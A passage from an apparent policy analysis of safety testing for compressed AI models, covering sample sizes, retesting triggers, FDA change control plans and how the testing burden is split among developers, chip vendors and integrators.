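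Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because neither version can look worse just by getting harder prompts. Prompts that get the same verdict from both versions cancel out, so the comparison depends only on the prompts where they differ. Suppose the original alone fails on 0.5 percent of prompts, the compressed version alone fails on 2.5 percent, and both fail on 1.5 percent. The overall failure rates are still 2 and 4 percent, but about 590 prompts are now enough. On average, the compressed version would be the only one to fail on about 15 of them, and the original on about 3. Using the same prompts would save almost nothing if the two versions' failures were largely unrelated.

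If the developer had to test every version its customers might use, three levels of precision, four chip families, three runtimes and five languages would make 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 180 combinations. Testing each with 1,140 prompts would require about 205,000 responses, plus 5,700 from the original model for comparison. Pairing, as in the example, would reduce this to about 106,000.

A large developer could do this much testing. Prasad and Pal's panel of AI judges assessed about 322,000 responses for a single study. But the developer would also need all the chips and runtimes, and people to check the automated judge. If a person takes a minute per response, labeling all 205,000 responses would take about 3,400 hours, and checking one in twenty would take about 170 hours.

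The results would also be harder to interpret than those of a single test. Even if compression changed nothing, 180 comparisons would produce about nine false alarms, roughly half of which would look like improvements. The simplest correction would raise the requirement to about 2,900 prompts per version, or roughly 520,000 in total. These tests would still cover only one behavior at one temperature setting. They would also exclude fine-tuning, which would create new versions that the developer has never seen.

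An integrator has much less to test. If the triage device uses one precision, one chip and one runtime, and works in two languages, the integrator needs results for 2 of the 180 combinations, or 2,280 responses. But once 90 integrators have each tested two combinations, they have together produced as many responses as the developer would have by testing all 180.

A single test by the developer can replace the integrators' tests only for companies that ship one of the developer's files unchanged. Much of the integrators' work isn't duplication, because if all 90 have fine-tuned the model differently, they are testing 90 different models.

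A narrower duty, under which the developer tests only the compressed files it publishes or recommends, is therefore easier to justify. Testing two such files, each on one chip and one runtime in five languages, would take 11,400 responses. A chip vendor could also test the files it distributes, and every customer that used them unchanged could rely on the results.

### Sharing the tests

Companies can share a test suite even when they can't share results. Building a suite means writing the prompts, translating them, deciding what counts as a harmful answer and checking the automated judge against human labels. A small integrator would find this much harder than running 2,280 prompts. If the developer published its suite along with the original model's answers, every later company could make a paired comparison without running the original.

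Williams and colleagues include a milder version in their proposed voluntary guidance, in which developers provide or recommend benchmarks and other methods for testing modified models. Platforms that host models for download, such as Hugging Face, could help distribute these benchmarks and methods. Meyers and colleagues point out that the AI Act barely deals with such platforms, although the platforms could pass on news of incidents, vulnerabilities and updates. A platform could also attach test results to each compressed file, so that the results reach companies the developer doesn't know about.

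A company could calibrate its model on the prompts in a public test and get a better score than the model deserves. To guard against this, an independent laboratory could keep some of the prompts secret and run them for a fee. It would need to replace the secret prompts from time to time, because companies would learn something about them from their test results.

A general suite also can't replace clinical cases. In the earlier example of a triage update, compression raised the share of missed urgent cases among patients with dark skin from 5 to 14 percent. Reliably detecting a change that large takes about 160 urgent cases per version from that group, or fewer if both versions are tested on the same cases. That is far fewer than 1,140, but the photographs have to come from real patients with known diagnoses, whereas anyone can write a harmful prompt. The integrator is more likely than the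 developer to have such photographs.

### What should trigger a new test

If companies had to repeat every test after every change, they would have a reason to leave known faults unfixed. The law therefore needs a trigger for retesting. Williams and colleagues say that a good trigger tracks risk closely, is easy to measure, is hard to game and doesn't apply to too many harmless changes. None of the obvious candidates meets all four criteria.

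| Trigger | Can a company apply it before testing? | Would it catch Kadadekar's worst 4-bit model? | How could a company avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of change | Yes | Yes, if the list includes quantization, but it would also catch harmless conversions | Use a technique that isn't on the list |
| Computing power used | Usually | No, because quantization uses very little | Stop just below the limit |
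| Measured behavior | No | Yes, if the test covers refusals | Choose an easy test |
| Departure from an approved plan | Partly, by checking the method | Yes, if the plan sets a minimum refusal rate | Write a vague plan |

Computing power, the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models, is the easiest trigger for testing to reject, because quantization uses so little of it. Measured behavior tracks the risk best, but using it as the trigger is circular, because a company has to test the model to find out whether it must. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies could rely on general capability benchmarks that many already run. Kadadekar's results suggest that these benchmarks could easily miss a loss of safety.

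A short test could break the circle. Any change to the weights, the cache precision or the runtime would require the short test, and a bad result would require the full one. By the formula above, about 135 prompts per version would usually be enough to detect a rise in harmful answers from 2 to 10 percent. Testing all 180 combinations would take about 24,000 responses. The short test would catch a collapse like the one in Kadadekar's worst model but would often miss a doubling from 2 to 4 percent, so a device that can injure people should get the full test whatever the short test shows.

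The rule also has to specify what counts as passing. If a company passes whenever its test finds no significant difference, it has an incentive to use very few prompts, because a small test rarely finds one. A better rule requires the company to show that the new version is not worse by more than a stated margin, which statisticians call non-inferiority. If the true harmful rate is 2 percent in both versions, the company would need about 770 prompts per version to show that the rate has risen by less than 2 points, or fewer if it compared the versions prompt by prompt. With only 50, it would almost certainly fail.

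### Change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets medical device manufacturers get approval for some changes before making them. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes in it without another application. The agency introduced the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress later wrote it into law for all kinds of medical devices. The FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

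A plan has three parts. The first describes each change and the performance it must achieve. The second is a protocol for making and checking the changes. According to the December 2024 version of the FDA guidance, the protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the procedure for releasing updates. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

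FDA's webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), explains how a manufacturer uses an authorized plan. The manufacturer first checks whether the plan describes the change, then whether it followed the plan's methods and met the plan's performance criteria. If so, it records the change in its quality system and releases the update. If not, it has to decide under the ordinary rules whether it needs a new application. It usually will, because plans are meant only for changes that would otherwise require one.

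A 4-bit triage model would therefore fall outside the plan if it missed the plan's minimum for patients with dark skin. It would also fall outside the plan if the maker had used different calibration images from those it had specified, even if its results were excellent. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that a manufacturer must carry out changes exactly as the plan prescribes. The trigger thus depends on both the method and the measured result.

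Manufacturers have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the sets used for retraining, tuning and testing, so that the model couldn't score well by recognizing patients it had already seen. They also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the old one in subgroups of patients. A compressed triage model needs similar testing, although Fibresolve's developers were retraining their model, not compressing it.

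The plans are optional, and each applies only to the version of the device the FDA authorized it with. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it needs a new application and has to establish the plan again. The system also covers only devices the agency reviews, so it wouldn't help with a phone assistant that has no medical purpose. And it puts duties on the manufacturer alone. If a chip vendor changes its converter without saying so, the manufacturer may unknowingly depart from its plan.

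A manufacturer also has to know in advance what it wants to change. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, point out that this is often impossible for innovative AI devices. They add that manufacturers in the United States and elsewhere have found that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. Having to specify changes in advance matters less for compression than for systems that keep learning, because a company can often foresee that it will want a 4-bit version on a particular chip. It is much less likely to foresee which base model it will want in three years.

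The EU may adopt the same mechanism for medical devices. The Commission proposed this in December 2025, and the proposal was still before legislators in late August 2026. The AI Act already exempts some changes that a provider planned in the initial assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that it doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. Freyer and colleagues want guidance on how to use the plans, and on what evidence and monitoring to require when a change falls outside one.

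### Reviewing small updates together

The periodic review of small updates that CERRE suggests has a good statistical basis. Suppose a triage device misses 4 percent of urgent cases, and each update adds 0.4 percentage points. Detecting the first increase, from 4.0 to 4.4 percent, would take about 39,000 independent cases per version, more than most companies could collect. After five updates the device misses 6 percent, and comparing it with the version originally assessed would take only about 1,900 cases per version. Reviewing the updates together can therefore reveal a decline that would be impractical to detect one update at a time.

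The FDA's system has two safeguards of this kind. A plan must assess the effect of each change and the combined effect of all of them. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one that has a plan, it must use the version that existed before any changes were made under the plan. Otherwise a gradual decline in one product could lower the standard for the next.

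To make such a review possible, the company should keep the original version's answers to a fixed set of cases. Keeping only the model might not be enough, because a later runtime may fail to run it or produce different answers.

### Who would bear the burden

Many of those who modify models are small companies or individuals, and a duty to test could be more than they can manage. Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. They worry that under such a duty start-ups would leave the market, others would ignore the rules because enforcement seemed unlikely, and there would be too few experts to meet the demand.

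The duty can differ from one party to another. Teichmann suggests that a small company that fine-tunes an open model for a niche use should document its limits and test that use, while the original developer deals with the model's basic flaws. A hobbyist who uploads a 4-bit file could just label it untested. A company that put the file into a triage device would then know it had to do the testing. But an exemption based only on a company's size would be a mistake, since a five-person start-up can make a device that thousands of patients depend on.

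Developers can object that they can't see how others use their models. This is a strong argument against making them test every product, and against some of the other duties Williams and colleagues list, such as monitoring customers' modifications or vetting them in advance. A developer can monitor changes made through its own online service, but not changes to weights that people have downloaded. If developers were responsible for every later change, they might forbid modification, which would hurt the small firms that rely on open models.

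But a developer can test whether its own 4-bit file still refuses harmful requests without knowing who will use it or on what device. A duty limited to the formats the developer publishes or recommends would avoid most of the problem. Such a duty might discourage developers from publishing compressed files, leaving compression to people with fewer resources. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by letting developers publish files without full tests if they clearly mark them as experimental.

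If only developers had duties, they could avoid them by moving the work to another company. Williams and colleagues give the example of a developer that sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune a model on data the parent company is not allowed to use. A developer could also have a subsidiary quantize the model. Making someone responsible for the version in the product prevents this, because the duty applies no matter which company produced the file.

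The duty would then fall heavily on integrators, which are often the companies least able to inspect a model. Meyers and colleagues warn that smaller providers may struggle even to get written agreements from all their suppliers. Still, an integrator can test a model's answers without understanding its weights. It can run the same photographs a clinic would use through the finished device, and is better placed to do so than the developer or the chip vendor.

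The integrator can't easily find the cause of a bad result on its own. It can withdraw the product, but without the original model's answers and the vendor's conversion records, it may not know which supplier has to fix the problem.
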